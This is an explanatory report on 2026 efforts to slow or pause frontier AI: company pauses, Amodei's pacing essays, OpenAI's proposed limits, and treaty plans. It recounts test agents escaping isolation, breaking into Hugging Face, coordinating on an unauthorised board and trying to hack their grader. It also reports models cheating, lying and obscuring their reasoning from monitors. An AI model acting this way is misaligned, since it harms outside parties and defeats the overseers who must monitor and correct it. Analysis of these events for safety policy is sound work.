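# Can frontier AI be slowed? What recent government and company measures change

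## What slowing frontier AI would mean, and what prompted the new measures

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the few companies able to build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. For years, intense competition pushed these companies to build larger and more capable models. In the second half of 2026, some of them held back parts of their own work for safety reasons. Other measures in the same period included a voluntary White House accord and several bills in Congress. The United States and China also held talks on AI and restricted trade in the technology behind it. Whether steps like these could slow frontier AI depends partly on politics and partly on the technical process of making a model.

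### How companies build a frontier model

The first and largest stage of training a model is pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict text and other data. A training algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers to improve its predictions on an enormous quantity of material, which takes weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model contains a great deal of knowledge but is a poor assistant, and later training makes it a useful one. Much of this later training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as repairing a faulty program, a grader scores each attempt, and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to high scores. The company tests the model's abilities and behaviour along the way.

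The next stage is internal use, when staff usually work with a new model before customers do, partly to build the next model. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and describe it as "full" when no human takes part. The partial kind has begun. According to Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that went into the company's codebase by May. The last stage is public release, which companies sometimes begin with a small group of chosen partners.

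A slowdown could act at any of these points. The bluntest method is to postpone a pretraining run. In August 2026, OpenAI intervened at a later stage. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, while it hardened the computer systems used for that training. The company held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run for longer but continued with smaller ones. The large run restarted on August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

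The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposes limiting how companies use their own models internally. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of ideas the group calls tentative, suggests that companies wait some months, perhaps nine, after a model finishes training before using it for AI research. Auditors would have to look at what a model was doing and decide whether it counted as AI research, which the group thinks is workable after some trial and error.

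The same proposals include rationing computing power, which would affect several stages at once. A company might have to spend at least 70% of its computing power on running existing models for customers and 25% on safety research. That would leave at most 5% for making models more capable, in effect a compute cap on AI research. Most research mixes safety with capability, and a regulator could rarely separate them, so the group would make companies publish the results and most of the code from work done under the safety share. A company that used that share to get ahead would then bear the full expense of work that its competitors could also use.

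### Pause, pacing and tighter governance

A pause is a halt to training or improving frontier models, either for a set time or until developers meet stated conditions. Under the AI Futures Project's strictest option, for example, companies would have to devote all their computing power to serving customers, leaving none for training. Even this would allow a little progress, because companies could stockpile training data before the halt began and human engineers could keep finding ways to run existing models more cheaply.

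Pacing slows the growth of capabilities without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. Under the nine-month waiting period, companies would keep training new models, but with older AI tools to help them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) wrote that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. He wants companies to take adequate time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have.

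Tighter governance, meaning stricter rules and oversight of how companies build, test and sell models, may not change the pace of research. Siegler (2026) noted in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that in August the White House was planning to vet frontier models before their wide release. A company waiting for clearance could still use the model in-house to build its successor. The public would see a delay, but the research might lose only the funding that the missing revenue would have provided. A waiting period on internal use has nearly the opposite effect, because customers could have a model for months before the company's own researchers could use it to build the next one.

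People don't keep these terms distinct in public debate. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI described its pause as evidence that it was "pacing model development", and that the company had never before paused any part of development over safety. The AI Futures Project counts a full pause as one way of pacing. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called "pacing" the milder term and noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. Readers therefore learn little from an announcement that a company is pacing itself unless they also know which stage of the work has slowed and for how long.

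### What would make a slowdown feasible

A slowdown is feasible if enough developers would adopt it, others could check that they had, and it would delay dangerous capabilities long enough to be useful. A measure can easily meet one of these conditions but not the others.

When a company chooses to slow down, outsiders need to know whether it will keep its promise once doing so becomes expensive, and the record gives some reason for doubt. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) recalled that Anthropic had once committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them, but rolled back that commitment in February 2026. Even if a company keeps its promise, a two-week pause in one kind of training may delay its progress by less than two weeks, since other research can continue. The AI Futures Project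 argues that a delay is worth most late in the process, when haste is more dangerous and more capable models can help with the safety work.

Competition also makes it hard for any one company to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the labs' position to a situation from game theory in which everyone would be better off if all held back, yet each does better by going ahead whatever the others do. Companies might escape it by agreeing on a shared limit, or legislatures might impose one. Amodei wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models, but he complained in June that AI was advancing "at a lightning pace" while legislation "moves very slowly", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

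A law in one country would leave open whether China would join. The AI Futures Project thinks American rules would slow Chinese developers somewhat even if China did nothing, because they would have weaker American models to learn from or steal. This supports starting with American rules, but it doesn't show how long the United States could hold back alone.

### What prompted the measures

Calls for a pause predate the models now in dispute. On March 22, 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It asked that the halt be public and verifiable and include every key developer, and that governments impose a moratorium if the companies did not act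 quickly. The letter has gathered 31,810 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The companies did not stop, and the institute's own *Anthropic warns of AI self-improvement risks, considers a pause* (2026) says the call went unheeded.

Amodei still thinks the 2023 proposal made little sense at the time, because nobody could have said what to do with the extra months. The letter did say that laboratories and independent experts should use them to write shared safety protocols, but Amodei argues that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. He compares using them for safety research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can act on their own and sometimes deceive or cheat, so they give safety researchers far more to study, which he thinks has changed the case for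 slowing down.

Anthropic also called for the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, in the June 4, 2026 essay that reported Claude's share of its code. In it, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark argued that the world should have this option so that safety research and social institutions could keep up. They wrote that several well-resourced laboratories, in more than one country, would have to stop under the same terms, and each would need to verify that the others had stopped. Someone would also have to decide what triggers the pause, what ends it and who judges disputes. Favaro and Clark noted that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and that arms-control regimes took decades to build. They wrote that a single company could pause immediately, but that this would mostly change which company was in front.

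Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if others at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This was only an expectation, and its conditions did not yet exist, so it did not bind the company to anything in June. Critics also doubted the premise, as Scientific American reported in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models it was testing for hacking ability had escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to take the answers to the test. The test was a benchmark called ExploitGym. To find the upper limit of the models' ability, OpenAI had reduced their tendency to refuse hacking tasks and left off the safeguards it applies to released products. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic,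 DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion on its own, and had reported it to the police, days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing.

The incident was larger than it first appeared. METR, an independent AI evaluator, found that roughly 700 agents (copies of the models working on their own) had attacked Hugging Face over six days. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, as Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and also got into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

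No one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, as Amodei acknowledges, but he was alarmed that the agents attacked targets nobody had told them to attack, cooperated closely, and tried to hack the grader that scored them. He worries that within six to twelve months a swarm with the same faults and greater abilities could take over the internet through a lasting network of hijacked computers. This is one executive's forecast, and the test conditions weaken it somewhat, because OpenAI had assigned the models hacking tasks and loosened their restraints. OpenAI says the models were narrowly focused on getting a good score. But the isolation failed at one of the best-resourced companies in the field. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, Axios reported.

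The incident also shows that rules that apply only at release do not cover every model. One of the models involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to offer to the public.

On July 28, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to produce "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They said this was needed because AI might soon automate AI research and so improve faster than people could understand or control it. The statement does not mention Hugging Face, although Nolan writes that the breach alarmed people inside and outside the companies.

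The statement has 1,386 signers, many of them senior. They include Amodei, Safe Superintelligence head Ilya Sutskever, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman told reporters that his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios.

The signers did not ask any company to slow down at that moment. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan that many of the signers he had talked to "don't want a pause" and wanted the ability to slow down later. Their personal comments varied. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the world must coordinate to slow the race. Sutskever warned that the effort would work only if it were international, and that doing it badly could make things worse. John Schulman of Thinking Machines hoped companies would start designing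 the mechanisms before the government became involved. Asking for tools has little effect on an employer until somebody uses them, so the list of names is weak evidence that the companies would accept a real slowdown. It is better evidence that many of the people building these systems believe no adequate means of slowing them exists yet.

### Main events, June to December 2026

- June 4: Anthropic calls for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development.
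- June: The US government takes Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days, by the count of Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*.
- July 21: OpenAI discloses that its models broke into Hugging Face during a test.
- July 28: Employees of frontier AI companies publish *Pacing the Frontier*.
- August 7: OpenAI slows work on Astra, an unreleased model, after finding that it may have critical hacking abilities.
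- August 18: OpenAI reports its two-week pause in reinforcement learning.
- September 12: Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind voice agreement the same day, according to Parekh.
- September 29: Signing of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement.
- November: Presidents Trump and Xi discuss AI in Shenzhen, as Catherine Thorbecke recounts in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).
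- November 30: Amodei announces, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.
- December 4: Three major proposals to regulate frontier AI are before members of Congress and none is law, by the count in Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

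## The case for slowing through company action and national law

Some people who want to slow frontier AI think companies and national governments can do so without halting research. Amodei (2026) makes the fullest version of this case in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and the September essay that preceded it. OpenAI's leaders have reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. Amodei and OpenAI's leaders both want research to continue, but think it has begun to outpace the work of making models safe.

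### Amodei's argument, premise by premise

Amodei's first premise is that AI has begun to speed up its own development. In September he wrote that progress had become drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. OpenAI's figures partly support this. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of experiments per OpenAI researcher reached its highest level in mid-August since the company began counting in January 2025. Several teams had stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems because AI agents now handled much of that work. But people still did nearly all the high-level planning, and they had to step in at least once in most of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

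The company reported these figures about itself, and a count of experiments doesn't measure progress. But the figures do show partial automation, which is enough for Amodei's argument if automation helps capabilities more than safety. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) wrote that current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to quantify. Honesty and good judgement are hard to quantify, so automated research may well make models capable faster than it makes them trustworthy.

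Slowing down helps only if researchers have something useful to do with the time. Amodei thinks they had little in 2023, but he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". Pachocki noted, for example, that the agents in the Hugging Face breach obeyed a rule against manipulating people but ignored the spirit of other values OpenAI had taught them in other settings. Researchers could not have studied that failure in a model too weak to carry out an attack. Pachocki also observed that safety advances have tended to arrive with more capable models. For instance, developers could not monitor a model's written reasoning until they had built models that reasoned in writing.

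That history supports the premise but also limits it. If researchers can learn things from each generation of models that they could not learn from the last, they will eventually run out of things to learn from today's models, and the later months of a long delay would be worth less than the first. Amodei evidently thinks that point is far off, but this is an expert's judgement, and nobody has measured how far off it is.

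Amodei also claims that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong, provided developers spend the time on alignment, the work of getting a model to try to do the right thing by human standards. The claim also depends on how hard alignment is. Amodei believes that with the right choices people can make the risks very small. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Amodei's position as a belief that competent operations and a moderate amount of caution will be enough.

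Pachocki's essay gives some grounds for the doubt. He says researchers have no satisfactory theory of how a model's training carries over to new situations, and thinks they are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. If alignment requires such a theory, two years spent on today's models may not produce it. The time could still produce better tests of whether a model is aligned, which Pachocki considers arguably even more important at present than the training techniques.

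The last premise is that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable. Amodei says democracies must not let authoritarian states build AI first. He also expects AI to bring great benefits, including cures for most major diseases within five to ten years. He believes companies can build it safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. Pachocki puts more weight on defence. He thinks the best argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is that people will need them to protect computer systems, and much else, from other AI.

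The worry about authoritarian states is also an argument against a slowdown, though a weaker one. In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei answers that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. His distinction between slowing and halting therefore depends on the size of the American lead. A country a year ahead can delay for a few months and stay ahead, but it cannot halt indefinitely and keep its lead unless its rivals halt too.

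### The three steps of September

Amodei's September plan starts with a step one company can take alone and ends with one that requires rival governments to agree, though he says the steps need not come in strict order.

Amodei begins with embedded evaluators, outside assessors with roughly an employee's access to an AI company. They would check that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help judge whether its models are aligned. They would examine the training process as well as the finished model, so the company would have to show outsiders some of its most closely guarded work. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks, and considers embedding them the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for other companies and, according to Amodei, had begun working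 with such evaluators by late November.

The next step is for frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Each would give up moving ahead as soon as it could, in return for knowing that its competitors had done the same. Amodei thinks this would give developers time for safety work while preserving their commercial position and the United States' lead. He concedes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

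Global coordination comes last. The United States and other democracies would seek whatever agreements they could with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance. In November Amodei described this more narrowly, as the United States coordinating with China on AI safety without relaxing export controls.

A company can take only the first step on its own, and that step does not slow AI development by itself. An evaluator can confirm that a company is keeping to a limit only after someone has set one.

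### The five principles of November

Amodei wants Congress to regulate frontier AI, and on November 30 he published what he calls an early outline of legislation, built on five principles.

The first is a duty to assess risk. Anthropic has long supported such a duty for commercially released models, but for some years it asked for little beyond disclosure. Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* explained that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them. Detailed rules might have burdened companies and still missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore backed transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, because it thought developers should disclose their safety procedures and tests and report critical incidents.

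Under the second principle, testing and auditing, companies would no longer judge their own models. In June Amodei had proposed a scheme modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, the US agency that oversees aircraft safety. A qualified third party would have to test any model above a set threshold of computing power. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make those dangers arrive sooner. The government could block the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks in any of these areas, subject to safeguards against political favouritism. Companies would also have to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to a strong security standard.

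The third principle would legally require embedded evaluators, so that Anthropic's competitors would have to admit them too. The fourth is a speed limit meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Companies would have to wait before using a new model to improve the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted 14 days for itself, as Parekh (2026) noted in *AI*, a newsletter post about the essay.

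The fifth principle, pacing the frontier, concerns the overall rate of progress. A law requiring companies to take the time that safety work needs, as Amodei asked in September, would go further than the June scheme, under which a company must pass aviation-style tests to release a model it has already built. A pacing rule could limit when the company may build a more capable one.

Amodei wants federal rules mainly to set minimum standards. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, he writes that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that a company that complies with the law should still be liable for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care. He rejects the view that liability could replace regulation. Mowshowitz agrees, arguing that the incentives are misaligned.

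Anthropic presents some of its recent actions as first steps towards this framework. These include delaying its next model and, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), moving more than 100 staff to safety work.

### The race to the top

Until Congress acts, Amodei relies on companies to spread responsible practices by example, which he calls a "race to the top". When one company adopts such a practice, some job candidates choose that company because of it. Amodei asks these recruits to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few candidates do so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and competitors can adopt safety techniques once the company has published them. Amodei distinguishes the race to the top from rushing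 to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

However, a company at the frontier also speeds up its rivals. Amodei acknowledges that the leading company can do the most to improve other companies' safety practices, but that being ahead "also accelerates the field". According to Pachocki, OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it believes it cannot stay at the frontier otherwise, even though he does not think that greatly accelerating the research is the right collective choice. A company that reasons like this will respond to a competitor's better model by automating its own research faster, even if it admires the competitor's safety practices.

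Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic draws others into two races, one towards better practices and one towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He thinks this is a bad trade-off because he considers even Anthropic's practices woefully inadequate. He also points out that Amodei himself says a company can set an example from second place, although Amodei says the effect is weaker there. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial competition is producing bad outcomes but questions whether the industry should police itself. He notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race its chief executive wants to slow, and that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei wrote his September essay.

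Recent events lend the mechanism some support. Karpf reported that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to the September essay. Then on November 22 OpenAI published internal measurements of how well its models predict text. In the accompanying essay, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) acknowledged that the figures would show competitors where OpenAI stood, but he judged the need for shared safety measures more urgent and linked to Amodei's essay at that point. But Anthropic was not the only company exerting influence. In a comment reproduced in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thanked OpenAI for the figures and remarked that this was more than Anthropic had shared.

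Companies are less likely to copy a rival's delay than its disclosures or safety techniques, because delaying means giving up time and revenue, while adopting a published technique sacrifices little. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission, and that its record validates the strategy. The most important part of that claim can't be checked, because nobody can observe how fast the field would have moved without Anthropic. The race to the top is therefore a better argument for admitting evaluators than for training models more slowly, and the case for slower training depends mostly on the proposed law.

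### Why OpenAI's leaders want limits

Pachocki's first reason for slowing is that developers understand little about the models they make. A company produces a model by repeating a simple adjustment an enormous number of times. He describes large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise developers, and says the results get harder to interpret as models become more capable.

Developers have two main ways to instil good behaviour, and he finds a weakness in each. They can reward it during reinforcement learning, which works well in the average case but can fail in situations the training did not cover. They can also build on the decent conduct a model absorbs from human writing during pretraining. That conduct may not survive later training on very hard objectives, because the model can learn to distort its well-meaning reasoning to justify whatever achieves the goal.

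OpenAI has therefore depended heavily on checking, mainly through chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works. The company rewards the results of that reasoning and tries not to reward or penalize the reasoning itself, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. It hid the reasoning from users of its first reasoning model, largely to avoid pressure to make it look presentable.

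Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on this tool less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and to other AI systems, many of which the company has to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and improved pretraining has made them much more capable without any written reasoning. He hopes researchers can fix some of these problems. For now, he believes no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

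This is a reason for delay that Amodei's argument does not depend on. If models are outgrowing the best tool for inspecting them, slowing down keeps that tool useful for longer. Pachocki would combine a slowdown with an effort to steer automated research towards alignment, and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards.

Pachocki's November essay made those standards more specific. Developers would promise not to cross shared limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they could better understand and monitor their models. A successor to chain-of-thought monitoring might count as enough progress. He chose perplexity because he thinks better prediction is the key to understanding advances in AI. He did not say where the first limit should be set or when it should take effect, as Stanciuc (2026) observed in *OpenAI’s chief scientist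 calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*.

Eight days later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a broader argument in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They believe AI should give people as much power over their own lives as possible and leave them in control of the future. They see this as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender control of the future. Good alignment would not remove the need for a limit, they argue, because even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*.

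Altman said their limit could rise as confidence in safety measures increased and human capabilities grew (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

### Where OpenAI's leaders differ from Amodei

Amodei proposes binding limits through a federal statute, with stronger state laws where states want them. In September, Pachocki also called for "widely mandated safety bars" for continued development, but he left open whether auditors, government agencies or international bodies should enforce them. OpenAI's November essays put more weight on promises between developers, and Altman and Brockman wrote that every frontier lab should be willing to make their commitment. Developers could agree on such promises faster than Congress could pass a law, but a company that refused to join would remain free to continue development.

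Amodei and Pachocki also differ on enforcement. Amodei would put outside evaluators inside each company, let the government block a dangerous release, and leave companies open to lawsuits. Stanciuc reported that under Pachocki's November proposal, companies would agree on common ways to test models and to check each other's safety claims. Competitors have the expertise for this and a motive to catch one another cheating. But they also share an interest in keeping the limits loose, which is a reason to want inspectors who do not work for any of them.

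They also want to limit different things. Amodei's proposals would mostly limit how soon a company may use a new model to build the next, and how quickly capabilities may grow. OpenAI's leaders would limit the level of capability, measured either by tests or in comparison with people. A waiting period is easier to define, but it expires whether or not the safety work has succeeded. Pachocki's limit would stay in place until researchers reached the agreed milestone. If they never reached it, development beyond the limit would stop indefinitely, and companies that had signed up to pacing would be in something close to the pause that Amodei rejects.

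## The case for a pause backed by an international agreement

The AI Futures Project replied to Amodei's November essay the next day. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) supports mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and agrees that the government should be able to block dangerous models. But he doubts that measures within the United States can make the risk very small. He thinks the country should begin with the pause that Amodei rejects and use the time to negotiate with China.

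### Why slowing down in one country would not be enough

Lifland thinks researchers need many years to learn, with high confidence, how to align superintelligence, even if AI systems speed up their work. The American lead over China is much shorter than that. If American companies held back until they knew how, Chinese developers would overtake them and might build superintelligence without knowing how to align it. Lifland concludes that keeping the risk very small probably requires both countries to slow down.

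The AI Futures Project also worries that even if alignment succeeds, a few people would hold too much power. *AI 2040*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and five co-authors that the project published in July 2026, argues that a tiny group of people, or even one person, would control the world's only superintelligent systems for some months. Some of their options would amount to taking over the world. The project does not expect the winner of the race to have much of a lead, or to slow down voluntarily.

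Lifland would therefore pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. American negotiators would then seek an international deal to slow development, similar to what the group calls Plan A or Plan S. If the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would fall back on Plan B.

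### Häggström's argument from uncertainty

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström also wants developers to stop, but his argument does not depend on how long alignment will take. After Amodei's September essay, he compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing to about 50. He argued that a driver who does not know where the edge is will still go over it at 50, only a little later, so the car has to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) decided that he had been too generous and that Anthropic's 14-day waiting period was more like slowing to 85.

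Häggström supports this with a calculation. Suppose that recursive self-improvement takes off and that, six generations of Claude later, Anthropic can no longer stop its AI from taking control. If each generation brings a 14-day wait and nobody makes any progress during the waits, the company gains 6 × 14 = 84 days. Häggström considers even these assumptions optimistic. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would add 360 to 540 days on the same assumptions. Häggström acknowledges that proposal but objects that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait unless its competitors must too.

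The comparison assumes that the driver can see almost nothing. A driver who can see 20 metres ahead is fairly safe at any speed that lets the car stop within that distance. Amodei wants tests and embedded evaluators to provide that kind of warning, and slower development would give them more time with each model. So the disagreement is largely about whether tests can identify a dangerous model before it does harm. Pachocki's report that models are outgrowing the best tool for inspecting them gives Häggström some support.

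Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of superintelligence, share his doubt. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody can reliably predict when AI systems will acquire dangerous abilities. They want countries to stop before anyone trains such a system, because once it exists, governments would have to control its use as well as the training of other systems.

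Not knowing where the danger lies is a reason to stop, but it doesn't determine when to resume. Plans A and S set different conditions for resuming.

### Plan A: developing AI slowly under joint rules

Under Plan A, the United States and China would regulate frontier AI together, and other countries that have large AI programmes or help make AI chips would eventually join. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the plan's writing, calls this joint regulation its linchpin. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* likens it to an arms control deal. Each country could take the time it needed to become confident in its own systems, without worrying that the other was cutting corners.

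In the scenario, the two governments reach their agreement in 2029. According to *Executive summary*, a summary of the plan by the pseudonymous blogger hardlyworking1, countries publicly declare their computing infrastructure and the whole world temporarily stops training new models, probably under checks that chips are only running existing ones. Training resumes after long negotiations. Several companies in several countries then improve their models slowly, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) announced *AI 2040* as a recommendation, not a prediction, and called it "the least bad plan we currently know of".

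Once training resumes, the main rule would be that companies must make all their AI research public. Kokotajlo wants them to be open about "everything but the model weights" so that outside groups can check on them, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Dozens of companies would then catch up with the frontier, so no one company would have sole control of the most capable systems.

Under Plan A, each government, rather than a world regulator, would police its own companies, and the other governments could verify that it was doing so. To deter countries from leaving, Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". A country's new data centres would either have off switches that its rival controlled or be built where the rival could destroy them without starting a world war. The United States might build in Mongolia, for example, and China in Canada. A government that broke the deal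 would then lose much of the computing power it needed to race.

Open research carries the risk that someone will publish a method for building superintelligence on modest hardware. In the online debate about the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one critic wanted criminal penalties for spreading advanced AI knowledge. A co-author replied that the plan already includes significant efforts to slow algorithmic progress, and that restricting speech would probably make it harder for the public to judge the risks. He was open to harsher rules if there were political will for them.

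### Plan S: halting progress towards superintelligence

Under Plan S, the MIRI researchers' draft agreement, countries would stop advancing general AI capabilities but keep using the models they already have. The agreement would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, fewer than the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model already public in 2025. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. No one could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

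The draft also bans research that would make general AI models more capable, but exempts specific applications such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues say they dislike restricting research but think a limit on computing power would fail without such a ban. Better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, developers would need 100 times less after a little over four years, and could match today's 10²⁴-operation models with runs small enough to escape monitoring. By one estimate, a single discovery, the transformer design behind current language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress.

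An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Their intelligence agencies would help look for violations. If a country broke the rules or refused to join, members would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could escalate to disrupting its AI project in other ways. The proposal compares this to past interventions against countries that violated arms-control agreements.

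The halt has no fixed end and could last for decades. The authors suggest several conditions for lifting it:

- Alignment researchers have a record, over years, of solving the problems they take on.
- There is an established consensus that their methods would work on superintelligence.
- Governments have strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems.
- A globally monitored project exists to develop AI with due caution.

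The AI Futures Project recommends Plan A over Plan S partly because it expects any complete pause to collapse. As hardlyworking1 summarises its reasoning, the race would then resume, perhaps in worse political conditions, and a longer pause would give a secret project more time to succeed. Scher and colleagues concede that leaders might one day have to choose between tolerating the risk of a secret project and abandoning the agreement. One of Plan A's authors wrote that Plan S "might even be better", so the preference for Plan A is not firm.

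Plan S would also give governments new powers to monitor computing and researchers. Scher and colleagues accept that an authoritarian government could abuse these powers, but they think the present course is worse because it might leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. They would limit the danger by defining the powers narrowly and sharing control among countries.

### Plan B: slowing down within the American lead

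Under Plan B, if negotiations failed, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China. It would also try to slow China down, which would let American companies take longer. Without a shared ban, the US government would have to restrain its own companies, and the slowdown could last only as long as the American lead. The group has worked out Plan B in less detail than Plan A. The scenario's branches for Plan B and Plan S both have ambiguous endings.

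Plan B is close to what Amodei proposes now. Lifland disagrees with him mainly about the order of steps, and would accept Plan B only after a pause and a determined attempt at a treaty had failed.

### How long alignment would take

Nobody knows how long alignment would take, and Scher and colleagues say they do not fully defend their pessimism. They point to easier problems that developers had not solved by 2025. Users could still word requests so that a model ignored its restrictions, and models cheated on tasks and lied to users despite their developers' efforts. The Hugging Face breach suggests that the cheating, at least, continued in 2026. These failures show that present methods are unreliable, but they are weak evidence about whether better ones are two years away or thirty.

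AI companies hope to shorten the work by having AI do it. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may not be able to solve the hardest problems quickly, and that more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. Developers would also have to align these systems, or at least control them, before relying on their work. Lifland says his estimate already accounts for help from AI, although he calls the companies' plans for it nebulous.

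A long halt might slow safety research. If Pachocki is right that safety advances tend to come with more capable models, Plan S would deprive researchers of some of the models they need to study. This is less of a problem for Plan A, under which training resumes.

However, the case for an agreement requires only that alignment work take longer than the American lead lasts, not that it take decades. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Yet Anthropic wrote, in an essay on two scenarios for 2028, that Chinese laboratories are "not far behind" in model intelligence, even though democracies have a substantial lead in computing power. If China is less than a year behind, Amodei is asking for more time than the United States can safely take alone, unless export controls widen the gap. This is a stronger argument for negotiating than Lifland's estimate of many years,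 because it starts from figures Amodei accepts.

### Whether a pause would persuade Beijing

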